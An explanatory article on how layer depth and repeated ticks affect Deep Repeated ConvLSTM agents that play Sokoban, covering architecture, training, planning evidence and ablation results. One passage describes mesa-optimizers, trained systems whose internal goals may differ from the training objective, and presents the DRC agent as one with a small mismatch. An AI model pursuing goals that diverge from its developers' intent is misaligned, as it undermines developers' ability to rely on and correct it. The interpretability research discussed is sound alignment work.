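# How layer depth and repeated ticks affect Deep Repeated ConvLSTM agents in Sokoban

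## Sokoban and the question of planning without a model

A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent is a neural network that plays games on a grid, most often the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) introduced the design. In a DRC(D,N) agent, D is the number of recurrent layers in the stack, and N is the number of times the whole stack runs before each move. The agent learns by trial and error and is given no model of the game or search procedure, yet in some ways it plays as if it planned its moves.

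Guez and colleagues compared agents with different values of D and N, and later groups repeated parts of the comparison. These experiments are ablations, in which researchers remove or alter one component of a system, leave the rest alone, and measure what changes. When the altered component is part of the design, each variant must be trained from scratch. Researchers can also ablate a trained network. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wiped selected parts of a trained DRC(3,3)'s memory and counted how many puzzles it could still solve. The usual measure is the solve rate, the share of levels an agent solves within the move limit.

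### The game

Sokoban takes place on a grid of walls and floor squares, with equal numbers of boxes and targets. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Stepping into a square that holds a box pushes the box one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case nothing moves. The player wins by getting every box onto a target.

Sokoban is hard because the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck there for good, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never leave it, so the box is lost unless there is a target along that wall. Boxes also block the player and each other. A single push can therefore make a level unsolvable many moves before the mistake becomes apparent. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is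 as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) built 200 levels around a corridor with one box and target at its entrance and another box and target at its far end. The player starts next to the first box. Pushing that box onto its target looks like progress but seals the corridor, so the player has to push it out of the way, go in, and deal with the far box. Their trained DRC(3,3) solved none of these levels when it had to act immediately.

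Ordinary levels contain less tidy versions of the same trap. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level in which the agent nudged one box a square to the right, then blocked a second box's route while trying to bring a third to its target. Each push was reasonable by itself, but the agent made them in the wrong order.

### The Boxoban levels

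Nearly all the Sokoban results on DRC agents come from Boxoban, a collection of levels that Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018) released publicly in *boxoban levels*. Every level is a 10x10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The outermost squares are always wall, so the playable area is 8x8.

A program generates the levels using a method from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017). It carves a room out of a solid block of wall with a random walk that picks a new direction with probability 0.35 at each step. It then chooses squares for the targets and the player, puts a box on every target, and plays the game in reverse, pulling the boxes away from their targets. Since each pull is a push run backwards, every position it reaches has a solution. The program scores each position by multiplying the number of times the player switched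 between boxes by the total distance between the boxes and their starting squares, so a level that needs only one box moved, or each box moved just a little, scores low.

The unfiltered set consists of levels generated this way, with 900,000 for training, 100,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Guez and colleagues used DRC agents to select levels for the harder sets. They first trained a DRC(1,1) whose memory was reset at every time step, so it chose each action from the current board alone. It solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts, which gave a medium set of 450,000 training and 50,000 validation levels. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, ran it on a separate batch of medium levels, and kept the first 3,332 that it failed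 to solve in ten attempts.

"Medium" and "hard" thus refer to difficulty for a DRC agent, and the grading did not use human judgement or solution length. This probably biases some comparisons. The medium set excludes levels that an agent without memory between moves could solve, so agents with such memory probably have an advantage there. The hard set consists of levels that one particular DRC(3,3) agent failed to solve, so it may disadvantage other DRC(3,3) agents more than networks of a different kind. The sets also overlap in difficulty because nobody removed the difficult levels from the unfiltered set.

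The groups also gave their agents slightly different inputs. Guez and colleagues used an image with an 8x8-pixel drawing for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues used one coloured pixel per square. Bush and colleagues left out the outer wall and replaced the colours with a code marking which of seven things each square contains.

### Learning without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and learns to collect more of them. A model-based agent has a model of its environment that predicts the result of each action, so it can try out moves in the model before making them. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, learns a model and uses it to run a tree search. A model-free agent learns to map observations directly to actions, without such a model.

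In 2017, Weber and colleagues found that a standard model-free convolutional network solved fewer than 60% of Sokoban levels after a billion training steps, and a larger version solved 70%. Their own agent, which learned a model of the game and used it to simulate five steps ahead when choosing actions, solved 85%. They argued that human players have to plan ahead in Sokoban, and they expected artificial agents to benefit from internal simulation in the same way. Two years later, Guez and colleagues trained a model-free agent that outperformed every specialised planning design they tried on Sokoban. Either the game needs less planning than people thought, or the network had learned to do some planning.

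The training method is of a type called actor-critic. At each time step, meaning one observation followed by one move, the network produces two outputs. The policy (the actor) assigns a probability to every possible move. The value (the critic) estimates the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

Both Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.97, so a reward fifty moves away counts for about a fifth of its face value. After a stretch of play, training compares the return that followed a move, g_t, with the critic's estimate, v_t, and shifts the policy's weights in the direction

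(g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t)

where π(a_t) is the probability the policy gave to the move. A move that turned out better than the critic expected becomes more likely, and a disappointing one less likely. IMPALA, the system that all three groups used, has many copies of the agent play in parallel and corrects for the fact that their weights lag slightly behind the newest ones. Nothing in this update requires the network to predict the next board or to compare one line of play with another.

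The rewards come from Weber and colleagues:

- +10 for finishing the level;
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target;
- −1 for pushing a box off a target;
- a small cost at every time step, to encourage quick solutions.

Random moves almost never solve a level, so an agent rewarded only at the end would have very little to learn from. The reward for each box lets it learn from partial progress. The matching penalty stops it from collecting points by pushing the same box on and off a target. As a side effect of the per-box reward, the wrong push in the corridor earns a point immediately.

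The penalty per step differs between papers. It is 0.1 in Weber and colleagues and in Taufeeque and colleagues, but 0.01 in Bush and colleagues and in Guez and colleagues, who otherwise follow the 2017 scheme. Over a 120-step episode, the higher penalty adds up to 12 points, more than the bonus for finishing, and the lower one to 1.2. An agent that uses moves for anything other than pushing boxes therefore loses ten times as much reward for them in one setting as in the other. The time limits vary less. Guez and colleagues stop an episode at 120 steps, and Bush and colleagues stop it at a random point between 115 and 120. Taufeeque and colleagues stop it between 91 and 120 steps in training and at 120 in evaluation, except on levels larger than the Boxoban ones, where they allow 1,000.

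### Behavioural signs of planning

Guez and colleagues thought many textbook definitions of planning were too narrow because they require an agent to consult a model and consider possible futures. A network trained to imitate such a planner almost perfectly would show the same foresight, and they doubted that a definition should exclude it because of what goes on inside. They chose to look at behaviour instead, and named three properties that an agent capable of planning ought to have.

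One sign of planning is generalization. There are far too many Sokoban boards to memorise, and a simple learned function will struggle to judge them all correctly, whereas a planner can work out the board it is given. Guez and colleagues therefore tested their agents on unseen levels, including some with more boxes than any in training. Another sign is data efficiency. Learning the rules of a game takes less experience than learning the value of every position, so a planner should need fewer examples. To test this, they trained some agents on as few as 1,000 levels.

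The remaining property is the ability to use extra thinking time, which should matter most where mistakes are permanent. Guez and colleagues replaced up to ten of trained agents' moves at the start of a level with an action that does nothing. During each of these time steps, now called thinking steps, the agent sees the board and updates its memory but cannot act. The DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium levels, but a simpler recurrent network did not improve.

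These signs are not equally strong evidence of planning. A network whose structure happens to suit grid puzzles could generalize well and learn quickly without planning. The benefit of extra thinking time is harder to explain without planning, because the board and the weights stay the same and only the amount of computation grows. Even so, a recurrent network starts each level with no information about the board in its memory, and it might need a few steps to reach its normal working state, whether or not it uses that state to plan. Bush and colleagues make the more general objection that the behaviour could come from complex learned heuristics that only resemble planning in the environments people have studied. Resolving the question requires evidence from inside the network and a definition of planning precise enough to test there.

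### Plans and search

Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. By their definition, an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. It can make these predictions without an explicit model of the world. They point out that this is close to older definitions. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and neuroscientists have defined it as choosing actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

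Researchers use probes to check for plans inside a network. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a specific fact from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The fact might be whether the agent will push a box off a given square later in the level, and in which direction. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It multiplies each weight by the matching activation in g, adds the results to get a score w_k·g, and picks the answer with the highest score. If the probe is usually right, the activations contain the information. The network might still not use it, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the probe would predict.

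Taufeeque and colleagues build this test into their definitions. For them too a plan is a sequence of future actions, which by itself is a very weak notion, since any agent that goes on to act has one. The stronger notion is a *causally represented* plan. Write z_t for the network's activations now, s_k for a situation later in the level, and a_k for the action the agent will take there. The agent causally represents its plan if some simple model m, such as a logistic regression, can predict that action,

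a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k) for k > t,

and if changing z_t changes the later actions in the way m predicts.

An agent can have a plan without searching. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the best. Suppose a box has two routes to a target. An agent searches if it considers both routes and picks the one it rates higher. If it instead plans one route, runs into a wall, and revises the last stretch, it has a plan but has not searched in this sense.

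The two groups reached different conclusions about similar agents, and much of the difference comes from these definitions. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in a DRC(3,3) but concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search. They found no place where the network stored a value for each competing plan, and the number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, needed to solve it. Bush and colleagues concluded that their DRC(3,3) does plan, but their evidence that it evaluates plans consists mostly of examples in which the agent appears to sketch a route, find it blocked and replace it. This is the weakest part of their case, because a sceptic could accept every example and still say that the agent is repairing a plan rather than evaluating it. By 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues had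 moved closer to the view that such an agent searches, after finding connections through which competing routes suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

Interest in these distinctions comes largely from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Those goals may differ from the training objective, and an agent that plans well towards the wrong goal is a worse problem than one that plays badly. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that knowing how networks plan and represent their objectives could help people detect or correct such a mismatch. In their plain-language summary *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) call the Sokoban work a first step towards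 finding mesa-optimizers automatically.

Their 2025 paper goes further and presents the DRC agent as an actual mesa-optimizer, with a small mismatch of the predicted kind between its learned objective and the training reward. Training penalized the agent 0.1 for every move, but the activations that represent a route do not encode its length. The agent still tends to take the shorter route, because that route usually connects box and target first.

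## How a DRC network computes one move

At each time step, an encoder turns the observation into a grid of numbers. A stack of D ConvLSTM layers processes that grid N times, and a head then turns the result into a probability for each move and an estimate of the return. Changing D or N alters only the stack.

### The encoder

The encoder and the stack both use convolutions. A convolution computes a new value for each square from the old values in a small window around it, using the same weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. This suits Sokoban because a push works the same way wherever it happens.

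In the 2024 network of Taufeeque and colleagues, the observation x_t is a 10x10 image with three colour values per square. Two convolutions with 4x4 kernels turn it into the encoded observation e_t:

e_t = W_2 ∗ (W_1 ∗ x_t + b_1) + b_2

Here ∗ stands for convolution, W_1 and W_2 are kernels, and b_1 and b_2 are biases, constants that the network learns to add. The result has 32 channels, each a 10x10 map with one number for every square of the board. Since no nonlinear function separates the two convolutions, they amount to one linear filter seven squares wide, which can only take a weighted sum of nearby pixels. The layers above have to detect anything that depends on a combination of features, such as a box with a wall behind it.

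Guez and colleagues start from an 80x80 image and shrink it to the same 10x10 grid with 32 channels, using kernels that move several pixels at a time. Bush and colleagues leave out the outer wall, so their grid is 8x8. In every version the encoder runs once per time step, and e_t stays the same through all N ticks.

### Inside a ConvLSTM layer

Xingjian Shi and colleagues introduced the ConvLSTM in 2015 to forecast rainfall. It is a convolutional version of the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that uses gates to control what it stores. Each layer of a DRC network keeps two grids of 32 channels. The cell state c is the layer's internal memory, and the hidden state h is the output that other parts of the network receive.

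Write d for the layer and n for the tick. The layer first computes four grids, one for each letter q in {f, i, o, u}:

a_q = W_q^e ∗ e_t + W_q^b ∗ h_{d−1}^n + W_q^s ∗ h_d^{n−1} + b_q

The three kernels apply to the encoded observation, to the output of the layer below at the same tick, and to the layer's own output from the previous tick. The layer then updates its memory and produces its new output:

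f = σ(a_f), i = σ(a_i), o = σ(a_o), u = tanh(a_u)

c_d^n = f ⊙ c_d^{n−1} + i ⊙ u

h_d^n = o ⊙ tanh(c_d^n)

The function σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1, tanh maps any number into the range −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate u is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory other parts of the network receive.

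If one channel at one square has 0.8 in memory, and f = 0.9, i = 0.5, u = −0.6 and o = 0.5, the new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.42. The output is 0.5 × tanh(0.42), or about 0.20. The layer does this calculation for 32 channels on every square at once.

These equations come from Guez and colleagues. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced σ with tanh in the output gate, so o can be negative and reverse the sign of the output. With o = −0.5, the example would give −0.20. They also added 1 to the forget gate's input at the start of training, so an untrained layer keeps about 73% of its memory at each tick instead of half.

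### Layers and ticks

Putting D of these layers on top of one another gives the stack recurrence. For each layer d from 1 to D,

(c_d^n, h_d^n) = ConvLSTM_d(e_t, c_d^{n−1}, h_d^{n−1}, h_{d−1}^n)

The subscript on ConvLSTM_d means that every layer has its own weights. Now let s stand for the cell and hidden states of all the layers together, and F for one pass through the whole stack. The repeat recurrence is

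s^0 = s_{t−1}

s^n = F(s^{n−1}, e_t) for n = 1, …, N

s_t = s^N

The first tick of each move starts from the final state of the previous move, and each later tick starts from the result of the tick before it. Every tick applies the same function F, so extra ticks add no weights.

A DRC(3,3) runs its layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 before it moves. A DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each, and a DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times. All three apply a layer nine times per move, but each layer in DRC(9,1) updates its memory of the previous move only once, while the single layer in DRC(1,9) updates its memory nine times as it receives the same board.

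A DRC network has two kinds of recurrence, which *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) calls temporal recurrence and depth recurrence. Temporal recurrence carries state between moves, and depth recurrence makes repeated passes over one observation. Setting N to 1 removes depth recurrence but keeps temporal recurrence, so even a DRC(1,1) can continue a computation it began at an earlier move. Anokhin and colleagues built DRC-like Sokoban agents with only temporal recurrence to study it separately.

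N is also the same for every position, so an agent runs as many ticks per move when walking down an empty corridor as when choosing between two risky pushes. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer that repeats its computation until the move probabilities stop changing by more than a set amount. On Boxoban levels that it solved, it used more repetitions when more pushes remained. A DRC agent cannot change N, so it can get more ticks before an important push only by making other moves first.

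### The head

After the last tick, the head takes the final layer's hidden state, h_D^N, and flattens its 10 × 10 × 32 values into a list of 3,200 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which a weight connects each input to each output, reduces these to 256 numbers. A ReLU function then sets any negative numbers to zero. One set of weights turns the 256 numbers into scores for the moves, which become the policy's probabilities, and another set turns the same numbers into the value.

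Only the head has separate weights for each square, which ties the network to boards of one size. The encoder and the ConvLSTM layers use the same kernels everywhere, so they could run on a board of any size. In Guez and colleagues' version, the head also receives the encoded observation through a connection they call the vision shortcut, which bypasses the ConvLSTM layers.

### Additional connections

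In the gate equations above, the encoded observation goes to every layer at every tick, unlike in an ordinary stack, where it goes only to the bottom layer at the start. A high layer can therefore use information about the board without depending on lower layers to pass it on.

Layer 1 has no layer below it, so the designers filled the empty input with the output of the top layer from the previous tick:

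h_0^n = h_D^{n−1}

This top-down connection sends the top layer's result back to the bottom layer, so all D × N = 9 module applications in a DRC(3,3) form a single chain. Without it, information could only move up to a higher layer or forward to the same layer's next tick. The longest chain, from layer 1 at tick 1 to layer 3 at tick 3, would then contain D + N − 1 = 5 applications. In a one-layer agent, the connection is redundant because the only layer is also the top layer and receives the same grid through two inputs.

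Convolutions with small kernels move information slowly across the board. To speed this up, Guez and colleagues adapted a technique called pool-and-inject from the 2017 paper *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It takes the maximum and the mean of each channel over the whole board, giving 64 numbers for a layer with 32 channels. A linear map W_p turns them into 32, and the network copies these to every square:

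m_d^n = [max(h_d^n), mean(h_d^n)]

p_d^n = Tile(W_p m_d^n)

The layer also receives p_d^{n−1}, which has its own kernel in each a_q. The pooled numbers can encode that a feature is present, but not where it is. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that some channels in a trained DRC(3,3) mark the next move at the player's square, and that pooling spreads this mark over the whole board for the head to read.

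Each layer's pooled input comes from the previous tick, so whether it reflects the current board depends on N, the number of ticks per move. With one tick, as in DRC(1,1) and DRC(9,1), the input summarizes the board before the latest move, however many layers the network has. With two or more ticks, the layers can use a summary of the current board before the agent acts.

The last addition is a boundary channel, a grid with ones around its edge and zeros inside. A convolution applies the same kernel at every square, so the edge of the board is harder to detect without this marker. Taufeeque and colleagues make the grid 12x12, one square larger than the board on each side. Applying a 3x3 kernel to it gives a 10x10 result in which only the outermost squares are nonzero.

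### Which parts the agent needs

Guez and colleagues retrained DRC(3,3) without some of these parts and compared the learning curves on unseen Sokoban levels.

| Change to DRC(3,3) | Result |
|---|---|
| No pool-and-inject | Much slower learning at first, same final performance |
| No vision shortcut | Little effect |
| No top-down connection | More variation between runs, slightly lower final performance |
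| Gated convolutional memory instead of ConvLSTM | Very close to the original |
| Simple convolutional memory instead of ConvLSTM | Unstable, with high variance |

They concluded that none of the three connections is critical. The vision shortcut probably adds little because every layer receives the encoded observation anyway. The small effect of the top-down connection is more surprising, since removing it cuts the longest chain of computation within a move from nine layer applications to five. The effect is probably small because the state carries over between moves, so an agent can continue unfinished computation at the next move.

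The test may also understate what the connections contribute. Guez and colleagues ran it on unfiltered levels, where the complete DRC(3,3) eventually solves about 99%, which leaves little room for differences in final performance. They also removed the connections one at a time, so pooling and the top-down connection, which both help information cross the board, may each have partly made up for the loss of the other. The ablations do not cover the boundary channel or feeding the observation to every layer.

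The memory experiments replaced the ConvLSTM with simpler layers. The gated version has no cell state and only one gate:

h_d^n = σ(a_o) ⊙ tanh(a_h)

The simple version has no gate either:

h_d^n = tanh(a_h)

Here a_h has the same form as the other a_q. A ConvLSTM computes four such grids. The gated layer computes two, so it needs half as many weights, and the simple layer computes one, so it needs a quarter as many. The gated layer performed almost as well as the ConvLSTM, although Guez and colleagues suspected that the gap could be wider in other games. The simple layer was unstable, so they concluded that a DRC needs some form of gating.

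Work on a trained network also suggests that the separate cell state matters less than the equations imply. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced parts of a DRC(3,3) with their average values at the first tick of every time step. Performance fell by 21% when they replaced the cell state and by less than 3% when they replaced the forget gate. When they replaced the hidden state or any of the other gates, the agent solved no levels. Most of the information kept from move to move thus seems to pass through the hidden state, which the gated layer also has. The complete failures are harder to interpret, because a network can also break down when an edit produces activations unlike those in training.

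Besides their ConvLSTM agents, Anokhin and colleagues trained agents with an even simpler memory. The layers of these agents consist of a 3x3 convolution and a gated linear unit, which uses one half of its input to scale the other half, and they have no cell state. The only recurrence is a connection from the network's final output at one move to its first layer at the next, much like the top-down connection in a DRC. As with ConvLSTMs, these recurrent agents stopped benefiting from extra layers sooner than similar agents with no memory between moves.

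### What layers and ticks cost

In the version of Taufeeque and colleagues, a ConvLSTM layer has four inputs with 32 channels each: the encoded observation, the output from below, its own previous output and the pooled summary. That makes 128 input channels. The four grids a_q together make 128 output channels. The number of weights in the layer is therefore

3×3×128×128 + 3×3×1×128 + 128 + 64 = 148,800

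The terms count the main kernels, the boundary-channel kernels, the biases and the pooling weights. There are only 64 pooling weights because this version combines each channel's maximum and mean separately, whereas Guez and colleagues use a full linear map.

A whole DRC(1,1) has 987,525 weights:

- 17,984 in the encoder;
- 148,800 in the ConvLSTM layer;
- 819,456 in the hidden layer of the head, which connects 3,200 inputs to 256 units;
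- 1,285 in the outputs for four moves and one value.

Most of the network is therefore the head, which accounts for 83% of the weights in DRC(1,1) and 64% in DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues report 1,285,125 weights for DRC(3,3), exactly two layers more than DRC(1,1). For any D the total is

987,525 + 148,800 × (D − 1)

and N does not appear in it. The weight counts for DRC(2,2), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) below are calculations from this formula. The size of the memory, also a calculation, is the number of values in the cell and hidden states, or 6,400 per layer.

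| Agent | Weights | Ticks per move | Module applications per move | Values in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 987,525 | 1 | 1 | 6,400 |
| DRC(2,2) | 1,136,325 (calculated) | 2 | 4 | 12,800 |
| DRC(3,3) | 1,285,125 | 3 | 9 | 19,200 |
| DRC(9,1) | 2,177,925 (calculated) | 1 | 9 | 57,600 |
| DRC(1,9) | 987,525 (calculated) | 9 | 9 | 6,400 |

Guez and colleagues published higher totals, 1,752,456 weights for DRC(1,1) and 2,042,376 for DRC(3,3). When Taufeeque and colleagues asked about the discrepancies, the original team confirmed that the new networks were of comparable size and that some of the published numbers were typographical errors. The two original totals differ by 144,960 weights per added layer, close to the replication's 148,800.

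The table shows why layers are hard to compare with ticks. DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) apply modules the same number of times, but DRC(9,1) has more than twice the weights and nine times the memory. If DRC(9,1) plays better, the reason could be the extra weights, the extra memory or different layers doing different jobs. DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) differ only in the number of ticks, so a difference in how well they play is easier to explain.

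Computation rises with both settings. Anokhin and colleagues estimate the work per move in their agents as

W ≈ L × E × C(d)

where L is the number of layers, E is the number of modules running side by side in each layer, and C(d) is the cost of one module of width d. (This d is a width, not a layer number.) They vary all three while holding W roughly constant, so an agent with fewer layers gets more or wider modules in return. The equivalent for a DRC is D × N × C, with the width fixed at 32 channels. Nothing compensates a DRC(1,1) for its lack of layers and ticks, and it simply does less work than a DRC(3,3).

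Guez and colleagues state that DRC(3,3) needs around three times more computation than DRC(1,1), but counting the multiplications in the Taufeeque version gives a ratio of nearly eight. Each module application takes about 14.9 million multiplications, and the encoder and head add about 2.6 million per move whatever the values of D and N. The total is 17.5 million for DRC(1,1) and 136 million for DRC(3,3). Guez and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the lower figure. It might refer to running time, which includes overheads that do not grow with D and N.

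More module applications per move also mean more sequential computation during training. Guez and colleagues compute each weight update by tracing errors back through 20 time steps. The longest chain of module applications over those steps is 20 in a DRC(1,1) and 180 in any of the agents with nine applications per move, and the computer has to work through the chain in order.

### How far information travels in one move

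A 3x3 kernel covers a square and its eight neighbours, so one module application can carry information one square in any direction. A DRC(D,N) applies its modules D × N times in sequence during a move, so information can travel up to D × N squares per move, which is nine for DRC(3,3) and one for DRC(1,1). These figures are inferred from the design, not measured, and they ignore the encoder, the pooled summary and the head.

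If a box and a target are on opposite sides of the 8x8 playable area, seven squares apart, information about the target takes seven layer applications to reach the box's square. In a DRC(3,3), it arrives during the third tick of the first time step, in time to affect the first move. In a DRC(2,2), which has four layer applications per move, it arrives in time for the second move. In a DRC(1,1), it arrives at the seventh time step, after the agent has already made six moves, one of which may have pushed a box into a corner, where it can't be moved again.

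Routes bend around walls, so a route's length can matter more than the straight-line distance. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that a trained DRC(3,3) extends its planned routes one square at a time, working from the boxes and the targets at once. If every application extended both ends by a square, an 18-square route would take nine applications, which DRC(3,3) completes in one move and DRC(1,1) in nine.

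The parts left out of this calculation can all carry information further. In the Taufeeque version, the encoder and the first layer's kernels together cover a 9x9 window, so even a DRC(1,1) starts with a broad view of its surroundings. The encoder of Guez and colleagues covers 20 pixels, or two and a half squares. Pooling combines information from the whole board but discards the locations, and the head receives input from every square at once. An agent with a short reach can therefore still respond to distant objects, but it will have more difficulty working out a long route step by step before it has to move.

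Agents with equal reach can differ in how quickly they plan, because information also has to arrive in a layer that can use it. In the seven-square example, a DRC(9,1) has information about the target at the box's square by layer 7, but layers 1 to 6 cannot use it there until the next move. A DRC(1,9) has only one layer, which can use any information that arrives at the next tick. In example levels from Bush and colleagues, DRC(9,1) took more moves to form a plan than DRC(3,3) or DRC(1,9), although all three have a reach of nine squares.

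## Solve rates and learning speed with different depths and tick counts

Guez and colleagues compared five versions of the DRC network on Sokoban. DRC(1,1), DRC(2,2) and DRC(3,3) have equal numbers of layers and ticks. DRC(9,1), with nine layers and one tick, and DRC(1,9), with one layer and nine ticks, make the same nine module applications per move as DRC(3,3). On the unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) learned quickly and ended up performing about as well as DRC(9,1), while DRC(1,9) did worse. On the medium levels, DRC(9,1) eventually overtook DRC(3,3).

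### Five configurations on the unfiltered levels

All five versions had the same training setup. Two hundred copies of the agent played in parallel and passed their experience to a learner running on four GPUs. Each update used 32 stretches of play, each 20 time steps long. The learning rate, which controls how far an update moves the weights, started at 0.0004 and shrank to zero over 1.5 billion time steps. Guez and colleagues trained each version five times, averaged the runs, and plotted the share of test levels solved.

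The published comparison is a graph, with the ordering described in words. Versions with more capacity generally performed better. DRC(3,3) solved 80% of the test levels after 20 million time steps and 99% after a billion. DRC(9,1) learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final solve rate. DRC(1,9) was less effective than DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1), although all three use nine module applications.

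DRC(3,3) learned faster than DRC(9,1) and finished level with it despite having about 40% fewer weights, so the number of weights did not determine how the three agents ranked. The weak result for DRC(1,9) has more possible explanations, because that agent has the fewest weights, the smallest memory, and a single layer that does all the processing.

DRC(9,1) may start slowly partly because it doesn't share weights between ticks. Each kernel in DRC(3,3) runs three times per move, so one time step of experience provides three chances to correct it, compared with one in DRC(9,1). Sharing can't be enough by itself, though, because the kernels in DRC(1,9) run nine times per move and that agent did worse. Guez and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

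The improvement from DRC(1,1) to DRC(3,3) is harder to interpret, because layers, ticks, weights and computation all increase together. DRC(3,3) does at least three times as much computation per move, but Guez and colleagues' graph compares agents after equal numbers of time steps. That is the right comparison when experience is hard to collect, as it would be for a physical robot. But Sokoban takes little computation to simulate, so the network probably accounts for much of the computation used in training. With the computation DRC(3,3) needs for a billion time steps, DRC(1,1) could train for at least three billion. Guez and colleagues do not report how well it would then play.

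Only two pairs of agents in the comparison differ in a single setting. DRC(1,1) and DRC(9,1) differ in depth, and DRC(1,1) and DRC(1,9) differ in ticks. Guez and colleagues give no solve rates for either pair. They also did not include a DRC(3,1), which would have shown what two extra ticks add to a three-layer stack. The evidence that ticks help therefore comes mostly from DRC(3,3) learning faster than DRC(9,1), and those agents also differ in depth.

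DRC(3,3) also beat DRC(1,1) in three other grid games: Boxworld, where the player must open locked boxes in the right order; MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man; and Gridworld, a navigation task with obstacles. Guez and colleagues report DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) only for Sokoban, so we don't know whether the trade-off between layers and ticks is the same in the other games.

### Medium and hard levels

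A test may be too easy to separate two agents that both solve about 99% of its levels. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) whose solve rate on the unfiltered test set rose only from 99.2% to 99.3% between one and two billion time steps, or one more level out of 1,000. Its solve rate on medium levels rose from 70.4% to 76.6% over the same period.

Guez and colleagues also trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) directly on medium levels. DRC(9,1) again learned more slowly at first, but after a billion time steps it solved 94% of the medium test levels, against 91.5% for DRC(3,3), so it failed on roughly 30% fewer levels. This suggests that the two tied on unfiltered levels at least partly because that test was easy.

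This does not show that layers are better than ticks for difficult puzzles, because DRC(9,1) also has about 70% more weights than DRC(3,3) and three times the memory. Either difference could matter more on levels that require longer solutions. Testing a DRC(3,3) with wider layers would have helped to separate the effects of depth and capacity, but Guez and colleagues used 32 channels throughout.

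The training levels made a much larger difference than the choice between DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1). The DRC(3,3) of Taufeeque and colleagues, which trained only on unfiltered levels, solved 70.4% of medium levels after a billion time steps. The original DRC(3,3), which trained on medium levels, solved 91.5%. This 21-point gap is more than eight times the gap between DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1), though the training levels don't explain all of it because the two groups also used different code and rewards.

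The way the medium set was filtered doesn't obviously favor either network, because both can do far more computation than the memoryless DRC(1,1) used to filter it.

The hard set is less neutral, because it contains only levels that a DRC(3,3) had failed to solve. Guez and colleagues tested a DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels, and it solved 80% of the hard set. But the DRC(3,3) used for filtering had reached only about 85% on a mixture that included easier levels, whereas the DRC(9,1) had reached 94% on medium levels alone. A DRC(3,3) with more training would probably solve many of the hard levels too. Guez and colleagues do not report a score for one, so we can't tell how much of the DRC(9,1)'s success came from depth.

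Levin Tree Search, which simulates sequences of moves and explores short, probable ones first, solved 94% of the 3,332 hard levels using probabilities from a trained DRC(1,1). The search took ten hours, or about eleven seconds per level, while DRC(9,1) took less than 48 minutes, or less than one second per level.

DRC(1,1) scored higher with a search that can try a bad push in simulation and go back, while DRC(9,1) cannot take back a push, so the higher score does not mean that DRC(1,1) is the better network. The result suggests that even the smallest DRC assigns useful probabilities to moves on most hard levels, if another program checks where those moves lead.

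### Replications and later agents

Taufeeque and colleagues trained DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and a ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrence, five times each. They plotted their learning curves against those extracted from the 2019 paper. The curves for DRC(3,3) and the ResNet were compatible with the originals, but the curve for DRC(1,1) was not. Their runs were also less stable than the originals, with solve rates that differed widely between runs and swung sharply during training. They left both problems for future work.

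The mismatch may have arisen because Taufeeque and colleagues tuned their training settings on DRC(3,3) and the ResNet, then used the same settings for DRC(1,1). Their other changes, such as a larger penalty per move, applied to all three networks, so those changes alone do not explain why only one curve differed from the original. DRC(1,1) still performed worse than DRC(3,3), which supports the original ordering. The size of the gap is less certain because it evidently depends on training as well as on the network.

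The replication also leaves out DRC(2,2), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9), so it does not test the trade-off between layers and ticks.

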